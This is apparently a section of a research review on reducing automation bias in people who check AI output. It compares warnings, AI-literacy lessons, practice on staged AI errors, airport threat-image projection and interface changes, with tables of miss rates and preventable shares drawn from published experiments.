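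The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

| Warning | AI on: unwarned | AI on: warned | Preventable share | AI off: unwarned | AI off: warned | Preventable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" (experiment 1) | 29% | 13% | 55% | 19% | 7% | 63% |
| "80% correct" (experiment 1) | 29% | 20% | 31% | 19% | 13% | 32% |
| General (experiment 2) | 29.5% | 17% | 42% | 27.5% | 13.5% | 51% |
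| General (experiment 3) | 35% | 32% | 9% | 24% | 15% | 38% |

A preventable share of 55% is large for a one-sentence warning, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, when the uninformed students had begun to follow the AI more and the warned students remained about as cautious as before. Vicente and Matute recommend telling users the error rate rather than the accuracy rate, which may be good advice, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant.

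The general warning worked well in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third while the AI was on. Both experiments used the same wording, so their results are best combined. The combined miss rate was 32% without the warning and 24% with it, which makes the preventable share about 26%.

In the third experiment, a group that never received AI help misclassified only 4% of these images. The AI therefore caused nearly all of the errors in the other two groups, and the warning did not prevent most of them.

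In every group that had AI help, participants rejected only about 1% to 2% of the AI's correct answers, and warnings did not detectably increase this rate. Participants who doubted an answer could usually tell whether it was right by looking at the picture.

### After the AI is switched off

In the third experiment, participants kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped using it, apparently because they had learned it as if it were part of the task. Without the AI, unwarned participants misclassified 24% of the relevant images, compared with 15% for warned participants and 6% for people who had never used the AI. The warning therefore removed about half of the 18-point gap between unwarned participants and people who had never used the AI.

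Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that never had AI help, while the unwarned group did. This argument is weak on its own, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The second experiment supports the conclusion better, because warned participants made significantly fewer errors across the whole task, and their advantage was about as large after the AI was removed. When the two experiments are combined, the preventable share of errors made without the AI is about 45%.

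The warning helped less with new cases. After the AI was switched off, participants saw some images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment, warned participants classified 59% of these images in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 66% for unwarned participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If the same thing happens at work, a reviewer who has used a biased tool for months may become bad at catching its errors. Clinicians could then repeat some of the tool's mistakes even after a hospital switched it off or asked them to decide before seeing its answer. However, the experiment lasted only about 13 minutes, and its participants had no professional knowledge to rely on.

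### More suspicion, but no better judgement

A warning has a different effect when people can't easily check the answer. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The control text was a general introduction to ChatGPT and took about a minute to read. The other text also explained how ChatGPT works and what its limitations are, gave examples of its mistakes and tips for using it, and took about four minutes. The students then decided whether to accept each of ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematical puzzles. Half of the solutions were wrong.

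The table gives the averages per student, with d′ and c calculated from the group rates. As before, a higher d′ means better discrimination and a lower c means a greater tendency to reject.

| | General introduction | AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 4 | 2.24 | 1.95 |
| Correct solutions rejected, out of 4 | 0.76 | 1.47 |
| Total oversight failures, out of 8 | 3.00 | 3.42 |
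| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The preventable share is 13%, which is not significantly different from zero. Wrong overrides nearly doubled, a significant increase. On these figures, students who read the literacy text became more suspicious but no better at telling correct AI output from incorrect output, and they made more mistakes in total.

A warning makes people want more evidence before they accept an answer, but it doesn't give them that evidence. When the answer is easy to check, they check it and find out whether it's right, but otherwise they go on doubting correct answers as well as wrong ones.

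The students' own answers suggest that many could not check ChatGPT's solutions. After rejecting a wrong solution, they chose from four options, one of them correct. They were right in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more correct ones. With the tissue images, by contrast, people who had doubts found evidence they could use. In the second of those experiments, the warning lowered c from about 0.9 to 0.6 and raised d′ from about 2.8 to 3.1.

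A general aversion to ChatGPT could reasonably explain Puppart and Aru's result. They doubt this because aversion should also have reduced the acceptance of wrong solutions, but that acceptance did fall, by seven percentage points. With only 36 students, the true effect could be zero or as large as the 18-point rise in wrong overrides.

Another weakness of the study is that the researchers excluded five students who had read the literacy text in under 30 seconds. This probably favoured the text, because it removed the least careful readers from only one group.

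Other brief texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), who found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, and Bo and colleagues (2024), who found that reminders to verify AI output did the same. A single small study shouldn't outweigh these results.

### From warnings to lessons

Researchers were trying to teach people about machine learning before chatbots became common. According to Puppart and Aru, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin reported in 2021 that a short text explaining that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, then studied machine learning lessons for the general public.

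In a study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), a tutorial helped people who overrated their own ability but could harm those who underrated it. An average across all participants would hide this difference, and an employer who gave everyone the same tutorial might make some good reviewers worse.

Longer teaching might give people a way to act on their doubts. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. They learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong, then practised judging answers and improving prompts on subjects unrelated to the later test. Two days later they worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. A control group worked on the same problems without taking the workshop.

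Pupils who had attended accepted 51.5% of the flawed prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. Treating each accepted flawed prompt as a missed error gives a preventable share of 23%. Pupils who had attended also rejected slightly more of the good prompts (25.6% against 20.8%) and had a higher d′ (0.53 against 0.28), but neither difference was significant.

The workshop most clearly changed what pupils did after accepting or rejecting a prompt. Among pupils who accepted a flawed prompt, 59% of those who had attended asked a follow-up question, compared with 28% of the controls. When control pupils rejected a good prompt, their answers were about four points worse out of 20 than when they accepted one. Pupils who had attended showed no such drop, probably because they could write a decent replacement. Wrongly rejecting a suggestion does less harm when the reviewer can do the task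 well without it.

These results are less reliable than those of a randomised trial. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test, so the analysis excludes them. Final scores differed by only about one point out of 20. The workshop mixed explanation with practice, so the results also don't show which of the two mattered.

Some newer studies measure outcomes that provide weaker evidence about oversight. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had 141 people play the part of a language model in training. They later rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 controls. But trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups (0.43 and 0.37 points), perhaps because both had read about AI's limitations. Lower trust could reflect better judgement or just more suspicion, and in other studies people's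 ratings of their own AI skills have predicted their performance poorly.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk and colleagues (2026) taught people about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. All participants watched a short video introducing the problem. The experimental group's second video explained how to notice the AI's agreement and their own bias, and gave five ways to prompt the AI more critically. Participants then ranked items in a survival scenario with help from GPT-4o, and the researchers compared their rankings with those of experts.

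This measure combines missed errors with wrong overrides, so it can't be used to estimate what share of failures is preventable. Sycophancy is still an important subject for a course, because a reviewer who checks a sycophantic AI's answer against their own opinion will find that the two agree, even when both are wrong.

### What a review of 35 studies adds

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. They list AI literacy among several factors that interact to produce automation bias, along with professional expertise, how hard the AI's output is to check and how complex its explanations are. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. A literacy course might therefore help some reviewers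 use explanations that would otherwise mislead them.

The link between literacy and reliance can be strong. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 study in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who were "extremely familiar". The two groups may also have differed in other ways.

The review is also of limited use on teaching because it excluded preprints and conference papers, which leaves out the Estonian experiment and Chiang and Yin's lessons. It is more useful on checking. Romeo and Conti found that people who put more effort into verification were less complacent about an AI's mistaken recommendations, and they consider users' engagement the most promising place to intervene. But in the flight simulator, ordering people to verify had no clear effect, so a course would need to change how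 reviewers work as well as what they know.

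## Experiments with practice on AI errors and feedback

A reviewer who knows that an AI system makes mistakes still has to decide when to look for them. Warnings and literacy courses mostly leave that decision to the reviewer. In failure practice, trainees encounter some of the system's errors and then learn which ones they missed. This should help them check more often and choose better what to check, because they have seen which cases the system gets wrong.

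Learning to check more often is probably easier than learning where to check, since one bad surprise may be enough. Knowing where to check is more useful to a busy reviewer, but people can learn it only if the errors follow a pattern they can recognise.

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) describes two feedback loops that give good reason to expect practice to work where instructions don't. Correct recommendations gradually raise people's trust and reduce their checking, while a failure they experience themselves lowers trust and increases checking.

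### Students running a spacecraft's life support

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested practice with failures using AutoCAMS, a simulator of a spacecraft's life-support system. When something breaks, such as a valve, a decision aid called AFIRA raises an alarm, names the fault and proposes a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the researchers know which readings each person looked at. Operators also have to record a reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

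The group's first experiment had 24 participants. The researchers told all of them that AFIRA could fail, and some also encountered wrong diagnoses during training. In the test, those participants checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though not always completely. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who checked least, so more checking should reduce these commission errors. The experiment did not demonstrate such a reduction, but with 24 participants it could have detected only a very large one.

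The benefit was also narrow. According to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses did not check the instruments more often when AFIRA gave no alarm. The researchers' own experiment tested practice with missed alarms instead. They warned 24 engineering students that AFIRA could fail, and later excluded one who had ignored the instructions. During training, AFIRA missed two of the ten faults for about half of the students. All the students got feedback on the faults they had detected. In the 100-minute test, AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth of 14 faults, misdiagnosed the last, and handled the rest correctly.

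| | Warned only | Warned, with practice on missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while AFIRA was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

For the first unreported fault, the preventable share is 77%, one of the largest in any training experiment, but it rests on very few people, since the percentages correspond to 8 of 10 and 2 of 11. The trained students did no worse on the second unreported fault, but they lost their advantage because the others caught up, apparently by learning from one real failure what the trained group had learned in practice. The case for practice is still strong wherever the first failure could kill someone.

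Practice on missed alarms did not reduce commission errors. The students seem to have judged AFIRA's alarms and its diagnoses separately. This is reasonable, because a tool that overlooks some bleeds on a scan may still be right about the ones it marks. Failure practice therefore has to include each kind of error that reviewers will face.

Insufficient checking also explained only part of the commission errors. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. A fifth of those who followed it did so right after opening every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

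Another process-control experiment added a one-week delay between training and test. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. In the test, they worked for three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Wrong diagnoses led to many more operator errors than missed faults did. People who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when the test aid gave a wrong diagnosis. They may have learned that the aid missed some faults but correctly diagnosed any it reported. Trust in the aid differed between the groups after training, but these differences disappeared during the test.

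### One early failure

Reichenbach and colleagues found the clearest fall in commission errors. Their 88 engineering students first learned to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test. They were then warned to check every diagnosis from AFIRA, a diagnostic aid, before they began working with it. For half of them, AFIRA's first diagnosis was wrong. Everyone received a wrong diagnosis at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

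| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it: no earlier failure | Followed it: one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The preventable share is 78%. However, the early failure and the final one were of the same kind and at most about two hours apart. Nearly all of the benefit came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses between the two failures. Among students who saw 20, three in one group made the error and two in the other. The effect may fade quickly, or the smaller difference after 20 diagnoses may be chance, since so few students made the error.

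The effect on checking lasted longer. Reichenbach and colleagues compared the two groups that worked through 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the relevant readings, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the gap persisted for the whole session. They took no longer to decide. But commission errors hardly differed between these two groups, so an employer who measured only checking would probably overestimate how much the practice had helped.

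One early failure also lowered trust sharply, and later correct diagnoses did not fully restore it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) likewise found that an aid's failures affect operators more than its successes do. This helps training, because a few staged errors can offset the effect of long periods without errors.

Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed. Four of these five seem to have looked at the readings without properly taking them in. Practice on AI errors that rewards people for opening the right screens would not help these students. An instructor could instead ask trainees to state what the evidence shows before they accept a diagnosis.

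Neither this experiment nor the missed-alarm experiment measured wrong overrides. Students could also get the correct answer from the instruments whenever they looked, while many AI reviewers have no comparable way to check.

### Teaching the weak spots of one model

The Berlin students learned that AFIRA could fail, but its failures followed no pattern they could learn. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to teach people where a particular model fails. They assumed that people treat a new case like similar cases they remember, and otherwise fall back on habit, so each teaching example covers a region of similar cases. Their algorithm looks for the example and region that would most reduce the errors of the person and model working together, adds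 them to the lesson and repeats.

If everyone learned exactly as the model assumes, and every case in a region called for the same choice, this method would achieve at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest error reduction possible with that number of examples. Because the guarantee does not cover how real people learn, the researchers tested the method on 150 online workers.

The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group first studied nine examples. For each example, they answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting cases, and wrote down a rule, such as that the AI is good at football questions. In the test, they could answer a question themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Workers in an untrained group could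 see the AI's answer before deciding.

Taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100 for overlap between their answers and the correct ones, compared with 57.6 for untaught workers. The lessons helped workers on the questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but taught workers did worse on those they gave to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). This was a hard test of teaching because only the untaught group could see the AI's output.

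Half of the taught workers wrote down the right rules, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the other half. Some of that gap may reflect ability, since people who can spot the pattern may also be better at answering the questions. Even the workers who wrote down the right rules did not always follow them. In a third group, which studied examples with the most influential words highlighted but got no contrasting cases, only 14 of 50 found the right rules.

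Since so many people failed to work out the rules, the next version of the method wrote the rules for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, use the following steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, along with people's unaided answers and a record of when people relied on the AI.
2. Convert each case into a point, so that similar cases lie close together.
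3. Search for regions where a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent the most errors. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same rule must suit most of its cases.
4. Have a language model describe the region in words, using examples from inside and outside it. Then find cases that the description fits badly, and have the model revise it.
5. Give the trainee a case from the region, show whether the trainee and the AI were right, and present the rule with more examples. Repeat the lessons that the trainee got wrong.

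The value of a region depends on what people already do there:

gain = sum over the region's cases of (loss under people's present habits − loss under the rule)

If people make 30 errors on 100 images of roads at night and the AI makes 18, the rule "use the AI here" has a gain of 12. If people already used the AI on all those images, the gain would be zero, and teaching them the rule would waste their time.

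The revision in step 4 matters because a first description can be too broad. In one example, the language model described a region as highways at night in various weather. After comparing the region with a busy city street, the model added that the highways had little traffic.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs with help from an object detector. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which explained each answer in one sentence. Each condition had about 50 participants. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct.

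| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Practice and feedback without written rules | 80.4% | not tested |
| Full lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Full lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Live recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the full lessons prevented 24% of wrong final answers, and people decided faster (5.9 seconds compared with 7.8). This was the only significant improvement over working with the AI without lessons. Everyone, including the group without lessons, had already read a card giving the AI's accuracy on different kinds of image, so the lessons helped beyond what that basic information provided.

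Practice and feedback alone did only 2.2 percentage points worse than the lessons with written rules, a difference that could easily be chance. Mozannar and colleagues take it as a sign that the written rules mattered, which is plausible, but practice and feedback alone may account for more than half of the improvement.

It is also unclear which failures the lessons prevented. Participants who had lessons pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for those who had none. Some of the benefit may have come because they overrode the AI less often when it was right, rather than because they caught more of its errors.

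The lessons made no difference to results on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think this is because the gap in knowledge between GPT-3.5 and the participants was so large, and because the model's explanations sometimes showed signs of uncertainty. People who get only 53% right on their own may also know too little to do better than the AI, even when they know it is weak. Live recommendations without lessons seemed to lower accuracy by five points, though that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

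An employer using this method would need data on the reviewers' mistakes as well as the AI's. In one set of simulations in the 2021 paper, teaching raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the algorithm had information on where people tended to err, and by about 3 when it did not.

### Fictional threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security has used staged errors on a much larger scale. Screeners search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and bombs, which almost never appear, and people are worse at finding rare things. Most airports therefore use threat image projection, software that occasionally inserts a fictional threat into the image of a passenger's bag. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) explains that the software immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed the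 threat, and records the result.

If inserted threats look artificial, screeners may learn to recognize the fakes rather than detect real threats. About one in six of the images at a large European airport looked artificial, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. This affected roughly 45% of images of loose items in trays but only 7% of images of bags. Using tests with 83 screeners, Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that the airport's miss rate for inserted threats would have been 12.8% rather than 11.7% if none of the threats had been oddly aligned with the objects around them. Artificial-looking images therefore make screeners appear slightly better than they are, but most of the recorded performance is probably real. The experiment did not measure how much inserted threats improve screeners' detection of real ones.

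The evidence is better for computer-based practice away from the checkpoint. At a medium-sized European airport, 97 screeners used a program that showed them images of bags. They decided whether each bag contained a threat, and the program then pointed out any threat. The first views were easy. As each screener progressed, the program gradually rotated the threats, covered them with other objects and put them in more cluttered bags. Another 112 screeners used a conventional program that had fewer threats and did not adjust the difficulty in this way. Both groups practised for about 20 minutes a week.

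The two groups of screeners started at about the same level. After three months, the average screener in the adaptive group did better than roughly 85% of the conventional group, and the adaptive group was still improving at six months. The conventional group did not improve, so practice time alone was not enough. The adaptive group's improvement was in sensitivity (d′), so it did not come merely from greater suspicion. The study omits the miss rates for security reasons, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of misses was preventable.

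The gains were largest for home-made bombs. Screeners at first detected these much less often than guns, but after six months of adaptive practice they detected bombs slightly better than guns. Detection of knives improved only a little. Practice also helped with threats that were not in the program but were shaped like ones that were. Results were very similar at a second airport, except that the conventional program there produced small gains.

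People who review AI output have the same main problem as the screeners. If an AI system is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer checks 200 cases a day, the reviewer will encounter about one real error per five-day week and may never find out about it. Adding two staged errors a day would make errors about eleven times as common and add only 1% to the reviewer's workload.

The comparison has limits. A gun looks much the same on any X-ray machine, while AI errors differ between models. The gun is also visible somewhere in the image, even if it is partly hidden or turned at an odd angle, whereas an AI error may leave no trace that the reviewer can see. And the AI's answer can sway the reviewer, a problem that a screener searching an image unaided doesn't have.

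Screeners who use automatic explosives detection are a closer match, because they must decide whether to believe an alarm. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), from the Zurich research centre CASRA, notes that people comply with such alarms more when a larger share of them are right. So if instructors stage many false alarms during live work, reviewers may reasonably start to dismiss alarms in general and then miss real threats. Staged errors should probably include missed problems as well as false alarms, in proportions close to those of the real system.

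Staging errors would also need more care in a hospital than at a checkpoint. The software would have to reveal a false diagnosis before anyone treated the patient, or use old cases whose outcomes are known. The staged errors might easily look artificial, as with the bomb in the shoe. A mistake that a researcher writes into a language model's answer could differ in style from the model's own mistakes.

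In the Michigan and Lahore trials, researchers planted AI errors to test physicians rather than train them. With a small extension, such a trial could test whether practice on AI errors helps. Researchers could reveal the planted errors to a random half of the physicians after each case, then test everyone on new cases a month later. Feedback might not be enough, though, since the fact-checkers Agarwal and colleagues studied were still overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every statement.

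### New errors and new versions

Little is known about how long the benefits of failure practice last. The Berlin students had lost most of the benefit after 20 correct diagnoses, at least for commission errors. In the experiment with 45 people, some effects of training remained after a week, but not all of them were useful. Airport screeners kept improving for six months, but they were still practising, so their results don't show whether the skill would survive a break. Practising for 20 minutes every week may suit AI reviewers better than taking a single course.

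Transfer is also limited. In the airport experiment, practice carried over to threats of similar shape, but in the spacecraft experiment it did not carry over from missed alarms to wrong diagnoses. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, taught workers scored 70.9 on topics the lessons had not covered, while untaught workers scored 72.9. Both figures are uncertain by about ten points, so the lessons could have slightly helped or harmed performance on those topics.

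Broader training may better prepare people for unfamiliar problems. A process-control experiment that did not involve AI errors tested people immediately after training, then two and six weeks later. Those who had drilled on particular faults were best at diagnosing the same faults. Training in how to shift attention between tasks and keep track of the whole system helped people diagnose new ones. This fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies for the unexpected. It also suggests that reviewers need both kinds of training.

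An update to the AI system can make a reviewer's knowledge of its weak spots out of date. Mozannar and colleagues point out that people need to revise their understanding of the system whenever it changes, though their experiments kept the AI fixed. Even a better model can lead to worse oversight. Suppose a reviewer has learned to check images taken at night, catches 80% of the errors there, and accepts everything taken by day.

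| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors at night | 100 | 20 |
| AI errors by day | 20 | 60 |
| Total AI errors | 120 | 80 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 40 | 64 |

The update removes a third of the AI's errors, but the reviewer misses 60% more errors than before because most now occur in the kinds of cases the reviewer has learned not to check. Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Gagan Bansal and colleagues on this trade-off between a model's performance and its compatibility with what users have learned. To prevent the extra failures, an employer would have to test the new version on cases with known answers to find its weak spots, then retrain reviewers before they start using it. The automated method takes less work than writing each course by hand, but someone still has to supply the answers.

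## What changes other than training achieve

Retraining reviewers after every update takes time, so an employer may prefer to change the task, for example by altering what the screen displays or how much work it takes to reject an output. If equally trained reviewers catch many more errors when the task changes, poor training was not the only reason reviewers missed errors. Results from the hospital with tiered drug alerts suggested this, but researchers could compare it with only one other hospital. Experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a task provide better evidence.

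### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker saw ten tables. Each table had a statement beside it giving a figure, such as the company's emissions from its own operations in 2020, and the worker marked the statement correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control which ones contained errors. They scored only the last seven tables, and the statements for four of those were wrong.

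Half of the workers had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggested one, while the others only had to click. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors stand but also made fewer wrong overrides. They handled 68% of suggestions correctly, compared with 66% for the others. That is about one extra correct decision for every seven workers, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics.

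Beck and colleagues suggest having a separate group make the corrections if the extra work discourages people from reporting errors. This would suit a job in which a missed error does much more harm than a wrong override. It might not help in other jobs, because looking for the right figure may have led some workers to discover that the AI's was correct.

The researchers also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and hard to win, though fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study still followed bad advice when offered a much larger one.

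The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the workers and all right for the rest. This made no meaningful difference either, which is surprising because one early failure made the Berlin students check more carefully. But the workers apparently received no feedback, so anyone who missed the early errors had no reason to become more cautious.

The kind of error mattered far more than any of these changes. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke the accounting rules, although the rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen. If the four scored errors were each of a different type, as the design suggests, the rule-breaking error accounted for about half of all misses. A lesson that raised detection of that error to 77% would then prevent about 35% of misses. No one has tested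 such a lesson, but the gap suggests that these workers lacked knowledge more than motivation.

Among the 1,230 workers who had completed a survey on their attitudes to AI a week before the task, those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, despite making more wrong overrides. The researchers did not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways. The task also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. In a job where the AI is wrong once in 100 cases, the same sceptics could easily do more harm than good.

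### A colleague's mark or an AI's

Relabelling the source of a suggestion can alter how professionals correct its errors, even when they can see the right answer. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw one with a single right answer, for which it was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or an AI system, then asked each teacher for their own mark.

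| Suggested mark of 5 | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, colleague's label | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the error in the harsh mark uncorrected when they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22%, based on an adjusted gap of 0.30 points. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference. Teachers corrected that mark poorly under either label, leaving their own marks nearly two points from the fair one on average.

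Lack of marking skill cannot explain the effect of the label, because random assignment should have made the two groups about equally skilled. Better training in marking would therefore probably not remove the effect, although training in how to treat an AI's suggestions might. The researchers are now developing such a course, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. Megalokonomou thinks the course needs to teach people how and when their own judgement is likely to go wrong, because telling them that AI can make mistakes is not enough.

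But the label accounts for only a small part of the failure. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, teachers ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark. Some may have stayed close to the first number they saw. Others may have disagreed about what was fair, since several wrote that marks should take account of illness, learning difficulties or a pupil's home life.

The reason the label mattered is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect to how able teachers thought the AI was and about 47% to how responsible they thought it was, shares that overlap because they add up to 120%. Teachers were asked about these perceptions only after they had chosen a mark, so some answers may have been justifications for it. They also rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases, which fits poorly with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it was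 more able.

The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not among older, less educated or less confident teachers. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they give schools little reason to assume that their most technically confident staff will oversee AI best.

Teachers also had no information about how accurate either source usually was, so some may have reasonably expected a computer to add up marks correctly. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) avoided this problem in *AI adoption by human experts*. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a test result for a suspected urinary infection and labelled it either as an AI prediction or as a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy under both labels.

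### Thinking before seeing the answer

If reviewers tend to stay close to the first answer they see, it might help to make them think before the AI's answer appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 online workers in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that contained less. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

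Some workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think, in which they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often workers picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
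| Designs that made people think | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the three designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, which means they prevented 25% of these errors. But people without the AI did far better on the same questions, so the designs undid less than half of the harm from the AI's wrong answers.

Overall accuracy barely changed. If a quarter of the scored questions came with wrong suggestions, accuracy on the other questions would have fallen from about 72% to 67%. The designs therefore seem to have made people more reluctant to follow the AI in general. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making a first judgement works better than waiting 30 seconds.

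More recent evidence on the order of human and AI judgments is mixed. In an experiment that Columbia DBMI describes, nearly 800 participants diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. But physicians also deferred more to the AI when its suggestion came first. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* therefore suggests requiring users to give their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The physicians who classified heart sounds did no better when they had to answer first, although that experiment was much smaller.

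Giving reviewers more information may help more than changing the order of the review steps, because a first judgement depends on the evidence available. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that background information about the patient improved professional radiologists' performance on average, while AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Training might correct these errors, but a hospital can supply the patient's history without retraining anyone.

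### Splitting a task into parts

Dividing a hard question into smaller ones could let reviewers concentrate on the parts where the AI is least reliable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about facts, science, long texts and whether an AI assistant was behaving deceptively. GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts on average, answered each part and rated its confidence in the answer. People answered the parts with the lowest confidence ratings, roughly a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

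Another group saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the whole question, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answers. The researchers tested both kinds of help on 122 questions for which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. It had answered 46 of them correctly and 76 incorrectly.

| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
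| Two AI answers shown | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Task split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Neither kind of help made a significant difference when the AI was wrong. Showing two answers helped mainly because people adopted the AI's answer when it was right. When its main answer was wrong, they still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time, and were then correct in only 22% of cases, usually because the other suggestion happened to be right. Averaged over all 122 questions, accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, which would look like a success for oversight.

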